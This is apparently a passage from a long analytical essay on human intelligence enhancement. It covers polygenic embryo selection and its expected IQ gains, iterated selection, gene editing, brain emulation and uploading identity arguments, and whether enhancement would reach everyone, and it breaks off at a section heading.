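Laws on choosing embryos by polygenic score vary widely between countries. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) compares ten countries where IVF is common. The United States has no law against the practice, while Britain's regulator considers it unlawful. Ishii judges that China, Japan, Spain, France, Germany, Italy and Australia probably don't permit it, because they limit embryo testing to serious hereditary disease and a few other medical purposes. Russia might allow it for disease. In recent surveys, about half of Americans accepted using it to select for intelligence.

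### The expected gain

Suppose a couple has n embryos and picks the one with the highest score. On average, the child's IQ will exceed that of a randomly chosen embryo by

gain = E(n) × 15 × r / √2

E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the average. For ten draws it is 1.54. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ in the general population. The square root of two appears because the genetic variance among full siblings is half that in the population.

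If a score explains 10 percent of the variance in IQ, its correlation with IQ, r, is the square root of 0.10, or 0.316. With ten embryos, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.316 / 1.414, or about 5 IQ points.

| Embryos | Score explains 4.9% | 10% | 14% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
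| 1,000 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 12.9 | 24.3 |

Choosing from more embryos soon stops helping much. The tenth embryo has a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, but the hundredth has only a one-in-a-hundred chance, and when it is the best, it is usually only slightly better than the previous best.

Estimates of a score's maximum accuracy vary. Branwen's 2016 analysis assumed that a score could explain at most 33 percent of the variance in IQ, in which case choosing the best of ten embryos would add 9 points. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the limit at 14 percent and the accuracy of existing scores at 4.9 percent. Gusev's figures come from comparing siblings. When researchers compare unrelated people, a variant can appear to raise IQ because it is common in families that also give their children a better education.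 This correlation helps a score predict the IQ of strangers, but is useless for choosing between embryos that would grow up in the same home.

The companies' claims look high by this standard. At Gusev's limit, a couple would need about 50 embryos to gain Herasight's 9 points. Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, parents should expect to gain only half of it, since an embryo chosen without the test would, on average, fall in the middle. Even a 7-point gain would require a score that explains about 19 percent of the variance. Either the companies' scores are much better than Gusev thought possible, or they are promising too much. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*,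 reports that fertility doctors and geneticists want the industry to slow down.

### What parents would really get

The formula assumes that the embryo with the highest score becomes a child. Branwen puts the typical number of embryos at about five, and the best one may fail to survive storage or to implant. Using records from IVF patients and the best score available in 2016, he found that these losses cut the expected gain from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7.

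The cells can also give misleading results. Clinics take them from the embryo's outer layer, which will form the placenta, and Ishii notes that they may not match the inner cells that become the child.

Polygenic scores usually predict less accurately for people of non-European descent, because most of the data behind them come from people of European descent. If a score explains a quarter as much of the variance in another population, the correlation between score and trait (r) falls by half, and so does the gain from selection.

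Parents usually care about more than intelligence, and each other trait they select for reduces the gain in intelligence. A couple who gave equal weight to IQ and one unrelated trait would get, in each, about 71 percent of the gain possible from selecting for it alone. Some traits may even conflict. Ishii cites research from 2022 that found a causal link between higher IQ and a greater risk of Parkinson's disease.

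Even a family that gained 6 IQ points could never detect the gain because, as Gusev points out, one person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

### Breeding in a dish

In a 2014 paper, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how to get past these limits. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) gives the abstract of an early version. There they expected ordinary selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that they estimated a gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos. That matches the last column of the table, so they were in effect assuming a score that explains half the variance in IQ.

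They saw far more potential in repeating the selection, a method called iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would:

1. score a set of embryos and keep the best
2. take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, in six months or less
3. combine the eggs and sperm into new embryos
4. start again, until the gains have added up

Iterated embryo selection would compress several human generations into a few years, with nobody born in between. Shulman and Bostrom estimated a gain of up to 65 IQ points after five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten, and up to 130 after ten rounds.

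There may be enough genetic variation for gains of this size. Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and a person has an even chance of carrying each one. An average person carries 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average. Under these assumptions, the limit in standard deviations is the square root of the number of variants. The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that as long as this square root is much larger than 6, selection could produce people superior to any who have ever lived. He gave von Neumann as an example of the ability that has arisen by chance so far. Hsu also pointed to maize, in which more than a hundred generations of breeding for oil content have produced high-oil and low-oil strains that differ by 32 times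 the original standard deviation.

But the breeders could throw away any plant that grew badly. Nobody knows whether the variants would keep adding up in a human brain so far outside the normal range, or what other effects they would have. An IQ of 230 has no clear meaning, since IQ ranks people against each other and there would be nobody to rank such a person against.

The hardest part is making the eggs and sperm. In 2016, a Japanese team led by Katsuhiko Hayashi grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in a dish, and some of them became healthy pups. This has proved harder with human cells. In 2025, researchers in Oregon moved the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made them shed about half their chromosomes. About 9 percent of the fertilized eggs developed for six days, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the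 Effective Altruism Forum, cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first baby born from eggs or sperm made from stem cells.

That would be one ordinary baby, produced in a single round. Branwen guessed that the full method would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Many couples might therefore have to share one batch of embryos. Their children would be less related to them than usual and more related to the other couples' children, which could put many parents off.

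### Editing embryos

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it can help a couple who have only one embryo. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos in 2018 and went to prison for it. In the United States, Congress has used its budget laws since 2015 to stop the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Origin Genomics, a New York startup founded by Cathy Tie, wants to show that repairing disease genes in embryos is worth the risk. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company is testing its technology on cells.

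Repairing one broken gene is far easier than raising intelligence. If the 10,000 equal variants in the example above account for half the variance in IQ, each is worth about 0.2 points. A laboratory would have to make 24 correct edits to match the 5 points gained by choosing the best of ten embryos, and about 500 to gain 105 points. If each edit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously harming the child, 24 edits would harm about 2 percent of children and 500 would harm 39 percent.

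The laboratory would also have to know which variants to edit. A polygenic score can predict a trait using variants that don't affect it, because they tend to be inherited along with nearby variants that do. Such a score can still be used to choose an embryo, but editing only the variants that have no effect would not change the trait.

### Drugs and gene therapy for adults

Selection and editing can't enhance anyone already born, so the obvious alternative is a drug. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate for attention disorders and modafinil for narcolepsy, and some healthy people take them to work longer. These drugs mostly affect alertness and effort. In an Australian experiment published in 2023, 40 healthy volunteers who took such drugs put more effort into difficult puzzles, but the quality of their attempts fell.

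Among cheap chemical treatments, iodine has a much better record. *SRG 4*, the notes of a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports that severe iodine deficiency lowers IQ by an average of 12.5 points. Fortified salt prevents this for a few cents per person a year. Typical gains from salt programs seem to be 3 or 4 points, about what choosing among ten embryos with a present-day genetic score would offer in theory. But iodine works by protecting a growing brain from damage, so it won't lift a well-nourished adult above the normal range.

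Gene therapy could in principle go further. In November 2024, the FDA approved the first gene therapy that surgeons deliver directly into the brain, for a rare inherited disease in which the body can't make certain chemical messengers. That therapy supplies one working gene, whereas raising adult intelligence would mean changing many genes in billions of neurons. Some of those genes probably act while the brain is growing, so changing them in an adult would be too late. *SFF's HSEE grant round* describes a 2026 program with $2 million to $4 million for human enhancement, a small sum for such an ambitious goal. Its list of projects includes editing genes in the brain, but its author thinks the embryo route is more likely to work.

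A more distant idea is to control the activity of the brain itself. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, calls this neuroscaping and counts antidepressants as a crude early form. He thinks people may have to enlarge their own capacities to benefit from machine intelligence and still decide what it is for. But he also sees a problem with any enhancement of an adult. A device set to maximize the feeling of understanding could give a mathematician the thrill of grasping a proof she has not grasped. If the treatment also changed what she cares about, she might be content with the result. But the treatment would have helped produce that contentment, so it could not serve as an independent check.

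### Twenty-five years to grow up

A commenter on *New cause area*, a post proposing that donors fund human enhancement, estimates that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. If parents choose an embryo in December 2026, the child will be born around September 2027 and reach that age between 2047 and 2052. Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045, when the child will be 17 or 18. The AI Futures Project, a research group that wants to slow AI down, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The child would then be about 13.

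Iterated selection would take longer. If a laboratory could make reliable human eggs and sperm by 2033, then completed ten rounds at six months each, and everything worked the first time, the first children would be born around 2039 and turn 25 around 2064.

One participant in the reading group rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with people in place of machines, and the logic holds equally well. But if each generation has to grow up before it can improve on the last, each round of improvement takes about 25 years. An AI company that needs three months to train a new model could complete a hundred rounds in that time.

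Supporters of enhancement answer that AI may develop more slowly than people think. *FAQ*, subtitled "Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?", argues that nobody has made a convincing case for confidently predicting human-level AI within 15 years. It points out that AI models need far more examples than people do to learn something and are poor at producing good new concepts. But now that an AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, it would be rash to count on having another 25 years.

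### Whether AI should wait for better people

Others accept that AI is coming fast and conclude that people should hold it back until enhanced humans are ready. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI clever enough to work out how to make superintelligence safe would already be dangerous, and that people would have no way to check its proposals. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, says that humans come "pre-aligned" because they share basic motivations and can usually follow each other's reasoning.

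*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of creating many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that chance would produce about once in a trillion births. Choosing among ten embryos would fall far short of this, but an average gain of 5 points could still greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. Among a million people, about 32 have an IQ above 160, and if everyone gained 5 points, about 120 would. A society that wanted more exceptional researchers could get them this way in 2052.

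Making humans more intelligent wouldn't necessarily make AI safer. MIRI pointed out in 2013 that a smarter humanity might be wiser about AI but might also build it sooner, because work on making AI powerful is easier to divide among many people than work on making it safe. Nor does being "pre-aligned" guarantee that enhanced people would act well. Fekete warns that nothing in the methods of enhancement "favors the saint over the monster", and people have used their intelligence for both good and evil. Someone seven standard deviations above the mean also might not reason in ways that other people could follow, which was half of the case for trusting enhanced humans.

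The post that proposed funding enhancement concedes much of the timing problem. It calls a pause or slowdown the top priority and says that even so, the world will eventually need a way out. Having enhanced people in 40 years instead of 50 might then cut the risk of catastrophe by "a percentage point or something", though its author is unsure that enhancement helps at all. This is a sensible reason to spend some money on biology now, but it depends entirely on a delay of decades, and the AI Futures Project is asking for one of 14 years.

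### Whether AI could speed up biology

Some hope instead that AI will arrive first and supply faster biological methods. AI could plausibly identify which genetic variants really affect intelligence, design safer editing tools and work out how to make human eggs from stem cells. The first highly enhanced child could then be born sooner, but would still have to grow up. Many side effects would also appear only in adulthood. To predict them by simulation, an AI would need data on people with such genes, and no such people exist yet.

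Treating adults would avoid the wait for enhanced embryos to grow up. In a discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a defender of enhancement suggests that brain implants or signaling molecules, which cells use to direct each other, could work much faster than changes to embryos. If an AI discovered such a treatment in 2030, someone who is 40 today might be thinking better by 50. This is the only biological route that could let people now alive join the singularity with enhanced abilities.

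Biologically enhanced people would still think with neurons. Someone who read ten times as fast as people today would still need about 59 days to read the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Better brains might help people understand more of what machines do and choose wiser goals for them, but Chalmers thought that people would eventually have to leave biology behind to match machines' speed.

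An AI able to invent such a treatment would have to be very capable, so it would have to be built before the treatment could enhance anyone. A government might try to allow AI systems built only for biology while holding back general ones. That would reconcile the two plans if the narrow systems could do the research, which nobody has yet shown.

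## Uploading and whether the person survives

Chalmers (2014) expects people to leave biology behind eventually to match the speed of machines, and in *Mind Uploading* he considers how they could do it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) notes in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* that signals travel through a brain at about 100 meters a second and through a computer at up to 300 million meters a second.

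Anyone considering uploading their mind to a computer would want to know whether they would survive it. Chalmers splits this into two questions, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

### Three ways to move a mind

In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and examine it layer by layer, recording where the neurons are and how they connect. They then load this data into a computer model that imitates how neurons behave. The process destroys the original brain. Many people expect this to be the first uploading method to work.

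In gradual uploading, a tiny robot enters the brain and attaches to one neuron. It learns how the neuron responds to different inputs. Once it can imitate the neuron well enough, it takes the neuron's place, and perhaps passes the work by radio to a computer outside. The robot then moves on to another neuron, and continues until none are left. The person could stay awake throughout.

Nondestructive uploading copies the brain and leaves it intact. The robots could learn what each neuron does without replacing it, or a scanner could record everything from outside the skull. Chalmers wrote that no scanner able to record enough detail was on the horizon. After the upload there would be two minds, one in the skull and one in the computer.

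People who die before uploading works might still have a chance. Some pay to have their brains frozen after death, though nobody knows whether freezing preserves enough information. A superintelligent AI might also rebuild a person from writings, videos and medical records, as Kurzweil hopes to do with his father. Chalmers jokes that he writes about uploading to give our successors a reason to reconstruct him.

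### What scientists have mapped and run

A connectome is a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system. To make one, neuroscientists chemically preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. AI then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The first connectome, in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of a roundworm, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. In September 2026, Google and its partners published the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, as Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone*.

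Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, survey how far this work has come in five species.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete | Basic behaviors in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | Complete for both sexes | Feeding, grooming and finding odors |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | Some eye movements and responses to motion |
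| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimeter, about 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain | Simplified networks that test the hardware |

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which produces the same outputs as the original, from emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

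In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. In its video, a virtual fly walks toward food, stops to clean off dust, then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain model had about 140,000 neurons, but only a handful of them controlled the body. Those few set the direction and speed for separate walking software, which engineers had trained to imitate real flies. Learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing.

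Two weeks later, researchers at the University of Washington showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could also learn to make a fly's body walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A realistic walk is therefore poor evidence that a fly's brain is producing it. Eon's head of engineering agreed that his company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

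A later experiment deals with this objection much better. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's wiring and did not train it. Two fixed rules connected it to a simulated body. Smells and approaching objects set how fast the sensory neurons fired, and the firing of the leg neurons moved the legs. Across nine arenas with walls in the way, the simulated fly reached 95 percent of 32 odor sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring, so that each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, it reached only 18 percent, which shows that much of its success depended on the fly's real wiring. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2 percent.

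The same experiment also shows what a wiring diagram leaves out. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies is known, and only seven passed. For instance, the neuron that triggers an escape jump could not transmit its signal until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand. In the model, any odor activated 68 percent of the cells that flies use to learn about smells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. The researchers had to cut the strength of one class of connection to 15 percent before the model could learn to avoid one particular smell.

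In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) lists other things that a connectome doesn't record, such as the exact strength and delay of each connection. He concludes that, despite the year's many virtual flies, "we have not uploaded flies".

These gaps would matter more in a person. Fly brains are much alike, and their wiring largely determines what they do. Mineault notes that learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex, so a model with human wiring but standard connection strengths might think like a human without having any particular person's memories. Scientists could try to work out the strengths by recording the living brain first, but nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult. They hope that studying small animals will show how to infer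 what a neuron does from its shape and molecules.

The size of the human brain is another obstacle. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging one mouse brain with 20 electron microscopes would take about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. A human brain would produce at least 2,000 times as much data. At the same rate, imaging it would take the 20 microscopes 10,000 years and cost at least $400 billion.

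These costs are falling quickly, partly because of AI. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers doubted that anyone would emulate a human brain within decades, but he thought three centuries should be enough even on cautious assumptions. He made this estimate before AI began to do research, so it may now be too cautious.

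### Whether the upload would be conscious

Philosophers disagree about what consciousness depends on. Biological theorists believe that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists believe that what matters is how the parts of a system affect one another, so a computer with the right organization would be conscious too. John Searle argued that computers only manipulate symbols without understanding them. On this view, simulating a brain would not produce thought, just as simulating a volcano does not produce a real eruption.

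Chalmers accepts that simulations lose some properties of what they simulate but keep others. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. He thinks consciousness is one of the properties that a simulation keeps, and he bases his argument on gradual uploading.

Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behavior never changes, and at every stage she says that she feels normal. There are three things that could happen to her consciousness:

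- It vanishes suddenly, when a particular chip goes in. The surgeons could then repeat the experiment and replace that part in ten smaller steps, and then divide those steps again. Either the loss turns out to be gradual after all, or a single neuron makes the difference between a full mental life and none.
- It fades. At some point she might see only in black and white, or hear nothing, while still praising the sunset and humming along to the radio. She would be partly conscious and able to reason normally, but completely wrong about her own experience.
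- It stays. She is as conscious at the end as she was at the beginning.

Chalmers considers a person whose neurons are replaced one at a time with functionally equivalent components. Her consciousness could disappear suddenly, fade gradually or remain throughout. He finds the first two very hard to believe and concludes that she would remain fully conscious. If so, a complete upload would be conscious as well.

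A biological theorist can answer that her consciousness would fade. Agar compares her to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies every forgotten name. People with the disease tend to notice a loss only when they fail at something they used to do easily. The woman with the chips never fails at anything, so she could not notice her mind shrinking.

This answer is consistent, but it separates what people experience from what they believe about their experience. If the woman could be sincerely wrong about whether she hears music, it is hard to explain how the rest of us know that we do. Functionalists also have a problem, because nobody can explain why any arrangement of parts, biological or not, should produce experience. Chalmers admits this and points out that the mystery is just as deep for brains as for computers.

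No experiment on the woman could show whether she is conscious, because the chips guarantee that she will say the same things either way. Chalmers expects most people to stop doubting once they have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains. He is probably right about that, but they would be just as convinced if he were wrong about consciousness.

The argument also requires perfect replacements. If neurons do something that no computer can calculate, a digital copy can't match them. A copy with small errors, like today's fly models, might behave differently from the original, and then the argument wouldn't apply.

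The brain does many quick things unconsciously, such as working out where a tennis ball will land. Agar worries that an upload running a million times faster than a brain might likewise have no thoughts that last long enough to be conscious. But every part of the upload would speed up together, so this would be a problem only if consciousness needs a fixed amount of real time. The owner could avoid the risk by running the upload slowly, but she would lose the main reason for uploading.

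Experts also disagree about whether today's AI is conscious. Fortune quotes Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who expects many researchers to treat AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says they are not conscious. A good upload would have a stronger claim to consciousness than these systems, since it would copy the organization of a brain that was certainly conscious.

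### Whether it would be the same person

Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experiences, but they would be two people, and if someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead even though the twin lived on. Having exactly the same mind as someone is therefore not enough to be that person.

This leads to his argument for pessimism. Suppose a man called Dave has a nondestructive upload. The next day there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and his friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. If the technicians had destroyed the body during the scan, DigiDave would be exactly the same. If he wasn't Dave when BioDave was alive, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could turn him into Dave. Destructive uploading would then kill Dave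 and replace him with a copy.

An optimist can reply that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely connected to him, which is BioDave if he exists and otherwise DigiDave. But this makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers thinks optimists have a better reply, based on the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit. If surgeons put the two halves of a brain into two bodies, and both halves worked, it would be arbitrary to call only one of the resulting people the survivor. Parfit suggested that the original person survives as both in the way that matters, even though one person can't be identical to two. Dave might survive as both BioDave and DigiDave in the same way.

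The argument for optimism starts with gradual uploading. In this thought experiment, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After one month, he is surely still Dave. No later month makes a bigger change than the first, so he should still be Dave after 100 months, when none of his biological brain is left. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing a tiny part of a brain can kill a person, or that Dave dies by degrees without noticing. But ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and few people think this slowly kills the person.

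The surgeons could then work faster. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. Instant destructive uploading is the end of this series, so perhaps he would survive that too.

A pessimist can reject the last step. Most people would say that a ship remains the same ship if a shipyard replaces its planks one by one, but that a replica built after the yard burns the original is a new ship. The intermediate stages may likewise be what allows a person to survive the change from one form to the next, in which case they matter however short they are. Chalmers considers this the pessimists' best reply.

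He does not claim to know who is right. He leans toward optimism and would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative was an increasingly slow biological life, but he would hesitate before a destructive upload. Philosophers were also divided in a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact copy out of new matter. Of the 931 who took part, 38 percent leaned toward calling this survival and 31 percent toward calling it death.

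Making a connectome destroys the brain, so the work on worms and flies has mostly advanced destructive uploading rather than the method Chalmers trusts most.

### A mind that keeps changing

Dave's circuits copied his neurons exactly. People who upload to keep pace with machines would want better circuits, and the improvements could threaten the person even if uploading did not. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider describes someone who gets a chip to improve her memory, then years later gets another that connects her to the internet, and keeps adding more. Schneider asks, "At what point will you even be you?" According to Fortune, she warns that people who enhance themselves may end their lives "unbeknownst to them".

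Chalmers thinks the original person survives if the changes are gradual and each stage of her mind follows reasonably from the one before. But the argument from Dave's 100 months is weaker here, because his mind worked in exactly the same way at the end as at the beginning. If any series of small changes preserved a person, surgeons could slowly replace all of a woman's memories, tastes and opinions with her neighbor's and she would still have survived, which few people would accept. Yet a five-year-old grows into a very different adult of fifty, and we don't say that the child has died. Schneider's objection is strongest against enhancements that remove what a person remembers and cares about, and weaker against those that only add to it.

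Vinge thought that any mind would face this problem if it lived long enough. A mind that never grew would begin to repeat itself after a few thousand years, until it was more like a loop of tape than a person. To live forever, a mind would have to keep growing, and Vinge asked "what fellow-feeling" it could then have with the person it began as. It would still contain everything that person was, but perhaps only as a tiny part. Such minds might also copy parts of themselves and merge with each other, making it unclear how many there were.

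Agar makes a similar point about people's present wishes. He suspects that most parents would be as horrified to learn that they will soon stop caring about their children as to learn that they will soon be unable to protect them. A woman who uploads so that she can look after her family for centuries might become someone who could easily do so but no longer wants to.

### Agar's wager

Agar argues that people can decide against uploading without settling any of these questions. He models his argument on Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. Agar supposes that someone is 80 percent sure that Kurzweil is right and uploads can think, which leaves a 20 percent chance that Searle is right and uploading would kill her. If she refuses, she lives either way, with whatever enhancements her biological brain allows.

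Agar doesn't put numbers on the outcomes, but the argument needs them. In this table, refusing is worth 100 and death is worth 0.

| Choice | Kurzweil is right (80%) | Searle is right (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Upload, if success is worth 110 | 110 | 0 | 88 |
| Upload, if success is worth 125 | 125 | 0 | 100 |
| Upload, if success is worth 200 | 200 | 0 | 160 |

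With the probabilities fixed, the decision depends on how much better a successful upload would be than staying biological. If the probability of surviving the upload is 80 percent, a successful upload has to be at least 1.25 times as good. In general, the minimum ratio is one divided by the probability of survival, so a person who was 99 percent sure of surviving would need a gain of only about 1 percent.

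Agar believes that people would gain little from uploading, even if it made them millions of times more intelligent. He compares the choice to one between two lotteries. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million pays for most of what they want. Similarly, a healthy person who could live for centuries and learn languages easily might have few wishes left that only an uploaded mind could fulfill.

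But keeping up with machines is one of those wishes. Someone who wants above all to take part in the singularity might rate a successful upload at far more than 125. Agar also sees little chance of a stable peace between uploads and people who stay biological. If he is right, refusing to upload is less safe than he suggests and should be rated below 100.

Agar makes an exception for someone who is dying, because refusing is also worth less to her. If cancer leaves her a few months, worth 5 on the same scale, even the upload in the second row is a much better bet. He expects such cases to be rare, because he thinks medicine will learn to extend life almost indefinitely before anyone can upload. Medicine has so far fallen well short of forecasts like that.

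In *Searle's wager*, Levy objects that people can't avoid every action that might kill them, because too many ordinary actions carry that risk. He also thinks uploading is probably less likely to mean death than Agar supposes. The first objection defeats the simplest version of the argument, in which any doubt makes uploading irrational. It does not defeat the version that assigns probabilities, because a 20 percent risk of death is far greater than the risk of driving to work. The second objection matters more, since a lower risk would reduce the gain needed to justify uploading.

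The 20 percent covers only the risk that the upload isn't conscious. There is a further risk that it is conscious but is somebody else. Of the philosophers in the 2009 survey who took a side, 55 percent chose survival. If the woman used this as her estimate for a destructive upload, her chance of surviving would be 0.8 × 0.55, or 44 percent. A successful upload would then have to be about 2.3 times as good as refusing. An opinion poll is a crude way to estimate the risk, but the calculation shows how much a second doubt can lower her chance of surviving.

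She might try to avoid the risk with a nondestructive upload. She would then survive whether or not the copy is her, but she would also wake up in the same body with the same slow brain. If the copy is not her, she would gain nothing except perhaps a close connection to a much more intelligent being.

### Benefit without a beneficiary

Even if uploading were open to everyone, it might not benefit any of the people who chose it. Suppose a country offers free destructive uploads and every citizen accepts. A year later, the government surveys the uploads, and nearly all of them say they are delighted. The survey would give the same results whether the uploads were the same citizens, new conscious people, or unable to feel anything. In the first case, the whole country has joined the singularity. In the second, the citizens are dead and millions of strangers are enjoying what the citizens hoped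 for, and in the third, nobody is enjoying it.

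## Whether enhancement would reach everyone

The country in that example offered its uploads to everybody, but real enhancements would probably be expensive, and the people who could afford them might use their new abilities to get further ahead. In his 1993 essay, Vinge credited this worry to an informal reviewer, who had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". In the magazine version, Vinge made the point himself. He thought millions of years of evolution had taught people to treat competition as deadly, but that much of this attitude may be unnecessary today because losers can adopt the winners' tricks and join their enterprises.

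An elite is less sinister if everyone else can soon copy it. Kurzweil thinks they can.

### Kurzweil's price argument

Kurzweil said at the Council on Foreign Relations that information technology, including computing, communication and genetic sequencing, halves in price about every year. His best example is the human genome, which cost a billion dollars to read the first time and later cost $1,000, a drop of about twenty halvings.

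Kurzweil answered the charge of elitism in a 2005 chapter that the blogger Alan reprints in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*. He wrote that a technology at first works badly and only an elite can afford it. Then it works a little better and is expensive, later it works quite well and is cheap, and finally it works extremely well and costs almost nothing. On this account, everyone can afford a technology by the time it works well. He estimated in 2005 that the progression from first stage to last took about ten years, and he expected it to take five by 2015 and two or three by 2025.

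Kurzweil usually cites mobile phones as evidence that enhancement would reach everyone. In 2011 he told a high-school student that a child in Africa with a smartphone had access to more information than the American president had 15 years earlier (Gonzalez and Kurzweil, *Will human intelligence amplication widen the divide between ‘haves’ and ‘have nots’?*). In 2024 he said of unequal access that "this issue goes away over time", according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*.

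Brain implants partly fit this pattern, because patients in today's trials bear the risks of the early versions while healthy people, rich or not, wait.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the newest version of an enhancement always costs $1,000,000. Each version halves in price every year after it comes out, and each year's new version gives its user twice the ability of the last. A man with $1,000 to spend has to wait ten years to afford a given version. By then, ten further doublings have made a woman who buys the newest version every year about a thousand times as able as he is.

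| Buyer's budget | Age of the best version they can afford | Lead of the $1,000,000 buyer |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 2 years | 4 times |
| $31,000 | 5 years | 32 times |
| $1,000 | 10 years | 1,024 times |
| $30 | 15 years | about 33,000 times |

Apart from rounding, the lead equals the ratio of the two budgets, so falling prices make every buyer better off without reducing the lead.

Faster progress would not narrow the lead of early buyers if it sped up the fall in prices and the rise in abilities equally. If prices halved and abilities doubled every six months, the man with $1,000 would wait only five years but would still be ten doublings behind. The shorter delays that Kurzweil forecast would narrow the lead only if prices fell faster than abilities rose.

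A writer for VentureBeat put a similar worry to Kurzweil, who expects people to rent extra brain capacity in the cloud in the 2030s. Kurzweil replied that a girl in Africa with a $30 smartphone already has access to the world's knowledge, and that the extra capacity would be just as accessible. The writer was not convinced, and thought that if he could multiply his brain capacity by 50 and a plutocrat could multiply hers by 1,000, the poor might manage only 5 or 10.

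With a constant delay, the ratio between early and late users stays the same while the absolute gap grows. Here the late user is always two years behind:

| Year | Early user | Late user | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 256 | 4 | 768 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 4 | 786,432 |

In a contest, the ratio may matter more. If two firms compete for contracts and each wins in proportion to its ability, the early user wins 80 percent of them in both year 2 and year 20. With a ten-year delay, it would win 99.9 percent.

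The ratio also stays constant only if growth is exponential. In an intelligence explosion, the relative gap would widen. If ability grew as in the a = 1.5 column of the earlier growth table, someone two years behind would have half the leader's ability in year 15 and a ninth of it in year 19.

### How early users could lengthen the delay

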